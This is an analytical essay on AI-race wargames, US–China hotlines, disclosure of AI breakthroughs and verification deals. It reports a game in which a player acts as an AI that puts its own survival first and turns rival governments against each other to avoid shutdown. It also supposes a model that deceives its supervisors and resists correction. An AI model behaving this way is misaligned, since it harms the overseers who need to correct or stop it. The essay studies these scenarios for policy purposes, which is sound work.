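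The 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and total almost 200 hours of play, or about four and a half hours per game. That is enough time for teams to make an agreement, suspect each other of cheating and see what happens, which the two hours of a Day After exercise don't allow.

The weakness of the Intelligence Rising findings is that they rest on the recollections of three senior facilitators, whom an expert in such interviews questioned in a structured way. Written records exist for only 17 of the games, whereas Pauly had archival records for all 26 of his Cold War games and could check what the players had said. When the facilitators report that something happened often, nobody else can count how often, because there is no full set of transcripts. People also remember a game that ended in war better than one in which four teams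 adjusted their research budgets.

The three facilitators also designed the game, partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from advanced AI. This creates a circularity that is hard to avoid, even if everyone is honest. A facilitator who believes that racing is dangerous will tend to rule that a hurried project goes wrong. Players then see a race end in disaster, and years later the facilitator accurately recalls that races in the game tended to end badly.

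The three facilitators' recollections are still useful. Few people are likely to have watched as many simulated AI races, and an experienced observer can notice things that a count of moves would miss, such as when a team stopped believing its rival. Their evidence is stronger on what players chose to do than on what those choices led to, because the players were free to do almost anything, but the facilitators decided the consequences themselves.

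The earliest of these games took place two years before ChatGPT was released, when many players would have had little experience with a capable AI system, and the latest took place in July 2024. Players today would have very different expectations about how fast AI can advance.

### The AI Futures exercise

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, one person plays the AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, took this part in a game with about a dozen people. The roles also included the American president and the president's chief of staff, and one player represented the entire AI safety community. Other games have had players for AI companies, China and Europe.

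A facilitator from the *AI 2027* team ran the session. Each thirty-minute round represented a few months. AI advanced at the pace of the *AI 2027* forecast, in which AI systems help build their successors and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. Adler played an AI and rolled dice at the start to determine its values. His AI was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good if it had to choose.

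This role adds another possible cause of a crisis between Washington and Beijing. In Day After AGI and Intelligence Rising, the two governments may fall out because of fear, rivalry or a misread signal. Here, a player may also be trying to turn them against each other. An AI that wants to avoid being shut down can benefit from a quarrel between the people who might shut it down, and its player may be advising both sides. Readers who know only that the game ended in war cannot tell which of these causes led to it.

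Adler points out that his plans were probably worse than anything a real superintelligence would think of, so the game may understate what such a system could do. But human nature, rather than the rules, creates an opposite bias, because a person who has just learned that he is playing a rogue AI will probably look for chances to behave like one. For an outside reader judging the game, this second bias seems to me at least as important.

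 The two biases pull in opposite directions, and nobody can say how far they cancel out.

The organizers have also varied the starting conditions. In one version the American leadership is unusually competent and worried about AI, and in another the Chinese leadership is. Such instructions determine much of the outcome in advance, because a president told to fear AI more than China will be readier to make a deal.

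There is little public record of these games. Players describe them under the Chatham House Rule, which lets them report what people said but not who said it, so readers can't know whether the person who ordered a missile strike was a retired general or a graduate student. In a LessWrong discussion, *thoughts on ai safety megagame design*, one commenter who had played an AI Futures game said it lasted more than six hours. The commenter wished the game could respond accurately to players' creative strategies, but felt that its responses depended on what the game master had time to improvise. Another commenter hoped to see the rules published.

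Personal accounts like these can show that a chain of events is possible and how it felt to the people involved, but not how common it is, because people are more likely to write about a game that surprised them.

### What each design can show about a move

Players in a Day After exercise can debate and recommend offering China a joint pause in training new models, but nobody in the room can respond for China by accepting the offer, rejecting it, or accepting it and cheating. RAND writes the second turn in advance, so the crisis develops along the same lines whether the group was conciliatory or belligerent in the first. The exercise can show that a group of Americans found the offer attractive, but not whether it would have calmed Beijing.

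The sessions give an incomplete picture even of American decision-making. The players act as a Principals Committee, which advises the president, and none of them has to make the final decision and answer for it. Recommending that a strike be prepared is a smaller step than ordering one to be carried out.

The one-sided format is good at revealing the reasoning behind a recommendation. Predd and colleagues found that players who expected AGI to bring a lasting first-mover advantage were more willing to consider steps that could destabilize relations with China, while those who worried more about the technology's safety leaned toward an understanding with Beijing. Because all the players had the same briefing, this is useful evidence that their disagreement came from what they believed about AGI, and it doesn't depend on guesses about how China would react.

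A game with a live opponent can continue past the offer. The Chinese team might agree to the pause, and the American team might then ask for inspections. The facilitator then has to decide whether inspectors could find a hidden data center. If the facilitator rules that they could, both teams relax and the pause holds. If not, the Americans suspect cheating and the agreement may collapse. The Chinese team's decision to agree is some evidence of how people in that position respond to an offer, but the success of the inspections reflects only the facilitator's view of inspections.

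The Chinese team also has to portray China believably, just as the Berlin games needed a believable Soviet Union. *Red Kraken* describes another approach, tried in July 2026 by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Members of both parties from two US House committees played the American side, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese side.

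An agent like this draws on a record that others can examine, and it won't soften its play out of politeness to a member of Congress. But a history of cyber operations includes only attacks that China carried out and that someone detected and reported. It contains few operations that Chinese leaders considered and rejected. An agent built from this history may well simulate attacks better than restraint, which would make it a poor test of whether a conciliatory move works.

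### How much repetition helps

More runs reduce the influence of chance, but slowly. Suppose none of six groups recommends a certain move. If the groups were a random sample, the true share of groups that would recommend it could still be as high as 39 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, because a move that 61 percent of groups avoid will be absent from all six runs about one time in twenty. The upper limit is 53 percent for four runs, as in Robot Insurgency, and about 16 percent for the 17 games of Intelligence Rising with written records. It would be about 7 percent if all 43 games could be checked. The groups are not random samples, so the real uncertainty is larger.

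Repeating an exercise also doesn't correct an error that every run shares. If a scenario is built on the false premise that AGI is twelve months away, a hundred runs will only show how players act under that premise.

Finding out what a move does requires changing it while keeping everything else the same. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a type of policy game that does roughly this. In Bartels's (2020) classification, these games compare decisions under different conditions, while other games explore how experts understand a problem. RAND's series is closer to the exploratory type, and Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game. The AI Futures variants do change the conditions, but the people and dice rolls also differ between games, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the change. A proper test of a hotline, for example, would give the same crisis to several dozen pairs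 of teams, let the teams in half of the pairs talk to each other, and have facilitators apply the same rulings to every pair.

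## Leader contact and hotlines

Calling the other side is one of the easiest moves a team can make in a simulated AI crisis. The caller can share facts ("the ship fired by mistake"), make promises ("it won't fire again"), or give both governments a reason to wait a day while they find out more. A rival who suspects a lie will react quite differently to each of these, though people who recommend hotlines often don't distinguish between them.

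A hotline between enemies should be most useful for gaining time, because agreeing to wait requires less trust than believing a claim or a promise. The listener has little reason to believe a claim they can't check, and even less to believe a promise, since it concerns things that haven't happened yet. But they can think the caller is probably lying and still agree to wait, as long as waiting does them little harm and may bring better information.

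In a race for AGI, however, a side that waits may lose a great deal. If the American team in the invented turn asked Beijing for two days of patience while the American model kept improving, the Chinese team could reasonably take this as a request to fall further behind.

### Accidents that nobody believes

American and Chinese experts with close ties to their governments have met for years in a Track 2 dialogue, meaning talks outside official channels. In one of their role-plays, which involved two countries called Green-Land and Blue-Land, a weapon from one country hit a plane from the other and killed the pilot. The side that owned the weapon had to show that it had meant no harm and that the algorithm had gone wrong. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (May 2024), a former senior American official said the participants quickly saw that in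 a relationship this tense, "nobody's going to believe either side".

Although this is one anonymous American's recollection, and the American side was arguing a position, the reasoning is hard to fault. The Americans used the scenarios to try to convince the Chinese participants, who preferred to discuss broad principles, that principles would not help in a real incident.

The group proposed settling most of the procedure before any accident. Neither government would let the other lead an investigation into its military, so the experts were drafting standards for how each should investigate itself. The other side would need some assurance that the investigators would find the cause and that the weapon would stay out of service until engineers had fixed the problem. A caller could then say more than "it was an accident". Taking a weapon out of service during a confrontation would be a costly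 signal.

Two other episodes from the dialogue show how a call could go wrong even when both sides are honest. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told DefenseScoop that the two sides had defined lethal autonomous weapons differently and talked past each other until they put their definitions in writing. On another occasion, a Chinese official suggested a safety level of 75 percent. When the Americans asked whether a 25 percent risk of an accident was acceptable, he asked what the harm would be: "One dead American?" He may have been joking. But if a government tolerates failures at anything like that rate, its rival may be just as angry about a killing it believes was an accident.

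In a 2018 run of the crisis exercise Red Horizon, the American team knew what was happening but never made a call. The exercise has up to 70 senior people from government, the military and industry play the United States, China, Russia and NATO. The Davis Center's *Race Against the AI* reports that the American team's monitoring system crashed, and AI software with the goal of winning took over the American forces and prepared a nuclear first strike. When the screen came back, it showed missile paths to Russia and China, submarines on the surface, and a clock counting down from fifty seconds.

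The American players asked whether the Russians and Chinese could see what was happening and how to signal that it was an error, but nobody had time to find out. The specialist who ran the team's computers cancelled the launches one by one and finished with about five seconds left. The other teams had noticed nothing, and the Americans kept the error secret until the final debrief.

A hotline would have been useless during the countdown. Afterwards the team had plenty of time to call, but it had good reasons not to. It was negotiating, and it would have had to admit that it had briefly lost control of its nuclear weapons. Silence worked because nobody else had been watching the submarines. If the Russian team had seen them surface, an hour without an explanation would have looked much worse than a prompt, embarrassing call.

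The crash was apparently a real software fault that the organizers hadn't planned. The account covers a single session and comes from an essay advertising a later one, so it can't show how often officials would keep quiet. But it does raise a problem for any hotline meant for AI accidents, because the government with something to report may be the one that least wants to report it.

### The Hoover Institution's Taiwan Strait game

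The best experimental evidence on how people respond to an AI accident comes from a game by the Hoover Institution at Stanford. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) reports on 214 national security experts who played the game in 48 teams.

The Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation*, the briefing for players, sets the crisis in 2026. The United States announces a package of advanced missiles for Taiwan and says up to 1,000 American advisers will be needed. China holds exercises that look like a rehearsal for an invasion, and Washington sends an aircraft carrier and its escorts. Chinese maritime militia boats crowd the American ships and fire light weapons at a helicopter. No one is hurt, and the American commander does not fire back.

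The players are deputy cabinet officials who must advise the president. He has given them three priorities, in this order: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis with China. The commander wants permission to switch on a new AI system that links the defenses of all his ships, tells friend from foe and picks targets. It can wait for a human to approve each shot, or it can fire by itself, which makes it 25 to 30 percent more effective in combat. It has passed its tests, but nobody has used it in a crisis.

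In the first move, each team describes the outcome it wants and chooses rules for opening fire, which range from holding fire no matter what to shooting at any Chinese vessel that comes close. The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some teams read that the system had judged threats correctly in 70 to 85 percent of tests, and others read 95 to 99 percent. Teams also read that the crew had either basic training or extensive practice under realistic stress.

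The second move begins the same way whatever a team recommends. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer connected to the system opens fire on militia boats and causes heavy casualties. Chinese social media users treat the dead fishermen as heroes and demand that their government punish the United States.

The researchers also varied China's reaction. In the aggressive version, Beijing declares the seas around Taiwan to be internal waters and starts regulating all flights to and from the island, while American intelligence reports a secret speech in which Xi Jinping says the time is ripe for reunification. In the milder version, Beijing condemns the shooting and announces live-fire exercises but calls for calm. Its militia and coast guard boats withdraw from around the carrier group, and American intelligence sees no new deployments. The teams then choose any number of responses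 from a list that includes attack, defense, sanctions, cyber operations, reserve call-ups and diplomacy.

An early version of *Human vs. Machine*, with 107 players in 21 teams, found that China's posture affected players' choices, while the crew's training made no difference and the weapon's accuracy had at most a weak effect. A later version tested teams' consistency. Teams that acted aggressively in the first move had a 94 percent chance of doing so again after the killings. For those that began with restraint, the figure was 65 percent, plus or minus about 15 points.

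That second number is less alarming than it sounds because the scoring is broad. Gathering intelligence counts as aggressive, and among the responses in the second move, only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalatory. A team could easily be scored as aggressive without wanting any more fighting. The researchers call the classification subjective.

The effect of China's posture is the important finding for hotlines because it means that players responded to evidence about what the other side wanted. However, the milder version combined a call for calm with the departure of boats. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two, though I suspect the departure accounted for most of the effect.

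A cleaner test would give some teams a call for calm while the boats stayed in place, and others a withdrawal with no statement. Diplomacy is the only option that could include a call to Beijing, but the game ends before anyone there could answer.

The language models in the study, all long superseded, chose many of the same actions as the human teams but differed on others, and GPT-3.5 was more likely than GPT-4 to fire on Chinese vessels. The models' simulated players rarely disagreed with each other, and describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference.

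In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, the journalist Joshua Keating (2026) describes playing a version of the game in Washington in the fall of 2025. He and a group of congressional-style staffers and China specialists played vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission. They switched on their system, which had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests, but required a human to give the final order before it fired. A few days later it malfunctioned anyway and killed American troops. American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence indicated that President Trump was close to declaring an alliance with Taiwan and basing troops there.

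All the groups in that session kept a human in the loop, however bad the crisis became. This is decent evidence that people like these participants distrust autonomous weapons, but the misfire was scripted, so their caution could not prevent it. The misfire also left Keating's team with the same problem as the weapon's owners in the Track 2 role-play. They knew that the killing was a mistake, but the Americans had every reason to doubt it.

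### Does a hotline calm a crisis?

The usual argument for a hotline has three premises:

1. When one government calls in a crisis, the other answers.
2. The person who answers believes the caller.
3. The leaders can make their own forces do what they agree on.

If all of these hold, two governments that want to avoid a war should be able to talk their way out of one.

Games make it too easy to get an answer from the other side. The other team is usually down the hall and ready to respond, or a facilitator replies on its behalf. In real crises, American officials have often found China harder to reach, even though the two militaries have discussed safety at sea under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement since 1998 and a telephone link has connected their defense ministries since 2008. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, the American ambassador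 tried for hours to reach officials in Beijing. In August 2022, China cancelled several sets of military talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Six months later, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, and Beijing declined a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin.

Refusing to answer a hotline call can make sense. It is an easy way to show anger, and a government that wants American ships to stay away from its coast may not want them to feel safe there. Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, arguing that Washington and Beijing can sustain such dialogues when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. That seems right in ordinary months, but holding regular meetings is easier than getting someone to answer the phone right after a collision.

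The weakest premise in the case for hotlines is that each side will believe the other. In the war game Proud Prophet, both sides explained themselves over a hotline and neither believed the other. A similar problem arose in a real crisis in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said it had picked the wrong building by mistake. President Clinton apologized, and a senior American diplomat later went to Beijing with a detailed account of the errors, but the Chinese government found it unconvincing.

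In a more recent case involving AI, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. It described a Chinese ship in the Middle East that was supposedly carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce the report, according to Biddle (2026) in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. American forces prepared to board the ship, and officials found the error only shortly before the operation (Geo News, *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship*, 2026).

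If Washington had called Beijing about the cargo, Chinese officials would have truthfully denied everything, and the Americans would have learned nothing. They would have learned much more from an offer to let inspectors search the ship at the next port. The episode is a good example of a crisis in which the caller would have been sincere but wrong. Biddle treats it as something that could have ended in human extinction, which goes much too far for one boarding that never took place.

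Better information may also matter most when trust is lowest. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, based on crisis simulations from 2023, concludes that gaps in what states know about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely, but only once the states are already fighting below the nuclear threshold.

The premise that leaders control events holds better for nuclear weapons than for anything else. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* explains that in China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can authorize a nuclear launch. Leaders have less control over militia boats and automated ship defenses. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at the American ships that were dropping depth charges on him. Even a perfect line between Kennedy and Khrushchev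 would not have helped him, because he could not reach Moscow.

AI could widen this gap by speeding up events. Keating reports a scenario from Stephen Herzog, a nonproliferation scholar, in which an American long-range missile with a conventional warhead fails to launch at a Chinese target, and an AI battle-management system reassigns the strike to a submarine just off the coast. This may be efficient, but it leaves Chinese leaders seconds instead of minutes to decide whether they are under nuclear attack, which is too little time for a call.

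A leader might even give up control on purpose. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, imagined Kennedy programming his blockade of Cuba to fire on any Soviet ship that tried to cross it. The threat would have been very credible, but Kennedy could have promised restraint over the phone only if he could still switch the system off. A Soviet leader who knew Kennedy could do that would have found the threat less frightening.

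A hotline can buy time even if the leaders don't believe each other. After the Belgrade bombing, Jiang Zemin took about a week to accept Clinton's call, and the two countries never agreed on what had happened. They didn't go to war, partly because neither was losing anything important by waiting. The boarding operation in 2026 also took some time to prepare, and the error came to light before it began. These cases suggest that delay helps when the danger comes from a mistake that someone can still discover. It would help much less in a crisis over an AGI project if one side had a preventive motive.

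### The channels that exist

All of these proposals are modeled on the line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. It was a teletype that carried written messages, not a phone link as Keating describes it. Writing is slower than talking and probably better suited to the purpose, since each side can translate carefully and consult before it replies.

In a shared statement on AI in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* considers it a win to get the same sentence into both governments' accounts of a meeting, but adds, "I wouldn't call it an agreement". Neither side can check how the other uses AI inside its military. Human control also doesn't remove the risk, raised in Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and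 Nuclear Command and Control*, that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information they use to make a nuclear decision. The humans who received the false report about the Chinese ship were fully in charge, and they prepared to act on it.

At the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch. Trump and Xi revived the subject at their Beijing summit in May 2026. When Xi visited Washington that September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Economic officials had discussed early warnings in New York before the summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

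*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House wrote of "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term "super intelligence" for AI in general, and the Chinese government wrote of "AI incidents". The difference is probably harmless, but neither text defines an incident. The two presidents confirmed they would meet twice more that year, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). These meetings may help the channel as much as its technical design does, because a leader who will soon meet the other in person has some reason not to lie to him on the phone.

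The U.S.-China channel for AI incidents was still unfinished in mid-November 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke on November 10 of a plan for rapid warnings about serious incidents. On November 12, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the two countries were still developing the channel, which would cover serious incidents involving each side's advanced models.

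A hotline's usefulness depends largely on who answers it. According to a Fudan University commentary that cites Reuters, trade negotiators on both sides now do most of the coordination on AI. They talk often, so a call is more likely to be answered. But a trade official who gets a call about a model that has escaped from a laboratory will need technical staff to judge whether the story is plausible. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models and follow up.

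Godek and Elmgren propose a fuller arrangement in which the two governments would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents together. Technical and industry representatives would take part. For military AI, the governments would adapt the existing defense hotlines instead of relying on a new one. Officers who know where the ships are would then be told about a misfire like the one in the Hoover game, but over the same telephone link that Beijing has sometimes declined to use.

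## Announcing or hiding an AI breakthrough

Disclosure here means deliberately letting people outside a project know what its AI can do, whether through a private message, a demonstration or a published paper. In the invented turn, the player acting as president refused to call Beijing because a call would confirm the American breakthrough. Keeping quiet was also a move, and the Chinese team drew conclusions from the photographs.

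A team debating disclosure usually thinks about the rival government, but an announcement also affects allies, the public and competing companies. An ally will want to know whether the new system protects it too, and may resent learning about it from a newspaper. Voters may call for safeguards, or for their government to win the race. Competing companies learn that the breakthrough is possible and perhaps roughly how to achieve it. A press conference reaches all of these audiences at once, so a team that wants to inform only one of them can brief it privately, though the news may leak.

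### The trade-off

Governments had to choose whether to reveal or hide military advances long before AI. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, winter 2019/20) studies military capabilities that depend on secrecy to work. A state that reveals such a capability may gain politically, for example by deterring a rival, but the rival can then look for a countermeasure. Keeping it secret protects its usefulness in war but gives up the political gain, since a rival can't be deterred by a weapon it doesn't know about.

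Most earlier scholars thought that states had little reason to reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long qualify this view for long peacetime competitions. They argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can be duplicated, presumably because losing one version then matters less, and when they doubt that the rival could counter it.

Hiding a breakthrough is also dangerous because, as Mahnken points out in *Selective Disclosure*, a rival that doesn't know what it faces may be overconfident and readier to use force. A Chinese team that thinks America is two years from AGI might press harder over Taiwan than it would if it knew the truth.

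Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* discusses why a state may reveal a secret capability during a crisis. It may do so as a substitute for military action, to make brinkmanship less risky, or to compensate for weakness on the battlefield. In an AI game, the American team might send Beijing a list of flaws its model had found in the software of China's power grid. This would prove what the model can do without damaging anything, but it would also let Chinese engineers fix the flaws, and Beijing might well take the list as a threat.

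AI fits Green and Long's conditions fairly well, because a model that has found one set of flaws can look for more, and this favors revealing a breakthrough. But what a government reveals about AI may also help others build it, a problem close to the technological diffusion that Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate in *Correspondence*. A laboratory that learns which approach worked can stop funding the ones that didn't. The length of the crisis also matters, because in a week-long confrontation the rival has no time to develop a countermeasure but can still order an attack.

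### Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise

Predd and colleagues report that, before responding, players in RAND's Two Moonshots saw a need to judge both the technical claim implied by China's twelve-month timetable and the American company's explicit claim to have reached AGI. Both claims were open to doubt. The timetable was only a plan, and governments often miss deadlines. The company was seeking government support, so it had good reason to overstate what its system could do.

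The company might also have misled people unintentionally. Players' advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on what they thought AGI was. Those who expected a first-mover advantage favored measures that would bypass the government's normal procedures. So a company with a modest definition of AGI could truthfully announce that it had built AGI and trigger a response meant for something far more powerful.

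Players often recommended public investment and looser energy rules to speed up American developers, and they discussed giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. A company that can get such help by announcing AGI has an incentive to announce early. The players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether an AGI would bring a lasting advantage. That seems sensible, since otherwise the developers asking for money would also be the people best placed to explain the breakthrough.

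In RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, the worrying AI system was Chinese, and players disagreed about what to disclose. A warning would help allies and companies protect their networks, but it would also show Beijing how much American intelligence knew, and possibly how it knew. Some players also wanted to seize or disrupt the Chinese system. A government considering sabotage will prefer to say nothing, because a public warning would alert the target.

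### What a rival should believe

Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a certain American laboratory has AGI. It also thinks that laboratories with AGI announce it 90 percent of the time, and that laboratories without it claim to have it 30 percent of the time, because they are bluffing, mistaken or using a loose definition. If the laboratory announces AGI, Beijing should raise its estimate to about 43 percent.

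Now imagine 100 such laboratories. Twenty have AGI, and 18 of those announce it. Eighty don't, and 24 of those announce it anyway. That makes 42 announcements, of which 18 are true:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43 percent

The announcement has more than doubled Beijing's estimate, yet it is still more likely to be false than true. Changing the laboratories' habits changes the result a great deal:

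| Laboratories with AGI that announce it | Laboratories without AGI that announce it | Beijing's estimate after an announcement | Beijing's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 82% | 3% |
| 90% | 30% | 43% | 3% |
| 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 30% | 8% | 24% |

As bluffing becomes more common, an announcement becomes weaker evidence of AGI. When laboratories with and without AGI announce at the same rate, Beijing learns nothing from an announcement, and its estimate stays at 20 percent. This is an example of Fearon's cheap talk. In the last row, laboratories that have AGI usually hide it, so an announcement is evidence that the speaker doesn't have it, and silence slightly raises Beijing's estimate that it does.

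Suppose also that Beijing would take some drastic step once its estimate of the chance that the laboratory has AGI passed 40 percent. If 30 percent of laboratories without AGI claimed to have it, an announcement would trigger that step, and more than half the time there would be no AGI to justify it. If 60 percent did, the estimate would reach only 27 percent and Beijing would wait. Frequent bluffing therefore makes announcements less dangerous but also useless for deterrence, because a laboratory that told the truth would not be believed.

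A demonstration that is hard to fake avoids this problem. If only 3 percent of laboratories without AGI could pass some public test, and 90 percent of those with it would take the test and pass, a pass would raise Beijing's estimate of the probability that a laboratory has AGI from 20 to 88 percent. But in this example Beijing acts at a much lower estimate, so being believed helps only if the rival responds to the truth by backing down.

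Games are a poor way to study bluffing because a team that plays only once has no record of true or false announcements. Its opponents must guess its honesty from their opinion of the real government or company it represents.

### When openness calmed Intelligence Rising and when it didn't

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw published research set off races among the companies. A team that learned its rival was close to the end of the technology tree might also attack while it still could. Both patterns seem to favor secrecy, but the facilitators also found that openly built hard power, such as conventional military strength, was less destabilizing than secretly built cyber power.

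These findings are compatible because the teams were learning about different things. When a rival can see existing military forces, it can estimate their size, build up its own, and conclude that attacking would bring unacceptable losses. A project close to radically transformative AI promises future strength but can't yet defend its owner, so news of it gives the other teams a reason to attack before the project is finished. This is the preventive motive again, and it would apply equally to a half-built missile force.

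Teams can't measure a rival's secret cyber power, so a nervous team will assume the worst. Teams often discover the program only when someone uses it and they have already been harmed.

The facilitators' comparison does not isolate the effect of visibility, because hard power and cyber power also differ in other ways, and a team can rarely use an army without everyone noticing. The finding about companies is easier to trust because it concerns what the players themselves chose to do.

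### Beijing's reaction to Claude Mythos

A real disclosure in 2026 drew reactions from all of these audiences. In April, the American company Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model that it said had found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems, web browsers and other software. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave more than 40 organizations access, under a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defenses. A Chinese commentary translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* explained that publicizing the threat would push people to defend themselves, while opening up the capability might set off a catastrophe.

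China was not part of Glasswing. At a Beijing conference in June, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, compared Mythos to a "cyber nuclear weapon". Shen (2026) reports in *Mutually assured disruption?* that Zhou complained American organizations could scan China's systems for weaknesses while China could not even see the model. He wanted a Chinese equivalent to deter the United States, as nuclear powers deter each other.

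Zhou also announced a breakthrough. 360 said its tool Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws, 105 of them confirmed by Chinese authorities, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In the same speech, Zhou admitted that Chinese models were still 20 to 30 percent behind in basic capability, but said 360 made up the difference by combining them with other tools and expertise. Zhou sells security software, so raising the alarm also helped his business. But the admission makes his announcement a little more believable, since he would probably have left it out if he were only bluffing.

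Other Chinese developers were also trying to catch up. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* recounts that in June a cofounder of Z.ai promised a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year. The article also argues that fear of what Mythos could do to computer networks led the White House to set up what amounts to a licensing system for the most advanced models. Anthropic's announcement therefore changed how the US government treated the whole industry.

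Chinese officials also saw Mythos as a possible offensive weapon, according to an August Bloomberg story summarized in InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), and asked why Anthropic denied China access even for ordinary purposes. They were drafting responses in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, but planned no immediate move against American developers and wanted to keep relations fairly warm before Xi's visit in September. That month China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, publicly named Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs of a leap in cyber capabilities that put critical infrastructure at risk. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that he did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

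The announcement contributed to fear and competition, but it did not cause a crisis. It may even have helped diplomacy. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* raised that possibility in the spring, and the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed on a regular dialogue in September, though they had many other reasons to talk.

The case doesn't show the effect of disclosure alone, because Anthropic announced the capability and withheld it from China at the same time. Much of the Chinese complaint was about being shut out. The reaction would probably have been worse if the company had said nothing and Beijing had discovered the model through an intrusion, though this can't be tested. Mythos was also far less capable than the AGI in the exercises. Zhou claimed that his company already had an equivalent, and the Z.ai cofounder expected a Chinese model to match it within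 months. A government that expects to catch up has much less reason to take desperate measures.

### Announcing a pause

A team can also announce that it has stopped an AI project. For example, an American laboratory might find that its newest model deceives its supervisors and resists correction. The president could then halt the project, tell Beijing why, and offer evidence.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) argues that an uncontrolled AI could threaten humanity wherever it is built, so a government project should be ready to give up the race if it finds compelling evidence that it can't build AGI safely. The paper proposes risk thresholds that would stop development and a group of specialists who would plan in advance for the diplomacy that would follow. If the Chinese project uses similar methods, the same evidence gives Beijing a selfish reason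 to stop too. A pause is also a credible sign of restraint, because a government bent on winning would be reluctant to give up its lead. Pausing often helped in the Intelligence Rising simulations.

A bare statement that AI is dangerous would convince nobody, because a government that is behind would want its rival to slow down whether or not the danger was real. Detailed test results and records of the model's behavior are more persuasive, but they also show how capable the model is and may hint at how the laboratory trained it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a version of this problem in their games, where publishing safety research could reveal insights into capabilities.

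Beijing might also draw the wrong lesson. Anthropic presented Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and Zhou concluded that China needed one. A Chinese leader who hears that an American model is too powerful to control may believe the warning, decide that Chinese engineers could control such a model, and speed up. Or he may suspect that the Americans are only pretending to pause and are still training the model elsewhere.

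The American laboratory could partly address this problem by sharing its test while keeping the model secret. Chinese researchers could then look for the same behavior in their own system, and they would trust their own results far more than American records. This works best when the two projects are about equally advanced. If the Chinese model is a year behind, it may be too weak to show the behavior, and finding nothing would make the American warning look like a trick.

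## Offers of inspection and limits on computing power

A government that announces a pause can secretly end it the next day, so a rival that wants more assurance will ask for an agreement and a way to verify it. At least five different kinds of offer are called deals, and they are easy to confuse.

A pause stops some kind of AI work for a time, usually the training of more capable models. A compute cap lets the work continue but limits the computing power anyone may use for it. An inspection right lets one side see what the other is doing but does not by itself forbid anything. In a joint project, the two governments build the most advanced system together or share control of it. A guarantee of political autonomy is a promise that whichever state builds such a system first will let the other keep its own government and values.

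| Offer | What the leader gives up | What the follower gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Further growth of its lead, and perhaps the lead itself if the follower works on in secret | The chance to catch up while the pause lasts |
| Compute cap | The use of its extra chips, which may be why it leads | The hope of overtaking with bigger data centers |
| Inspection right | Secrets, possibly including the methods behind its lead | Secrets, including how far behind it is |
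| Joint project | Sole control of the result | An independent program of its own |
| Guarantee of autonomy | The power to dictate terms after winning | The option of attacking before the leader finishes |

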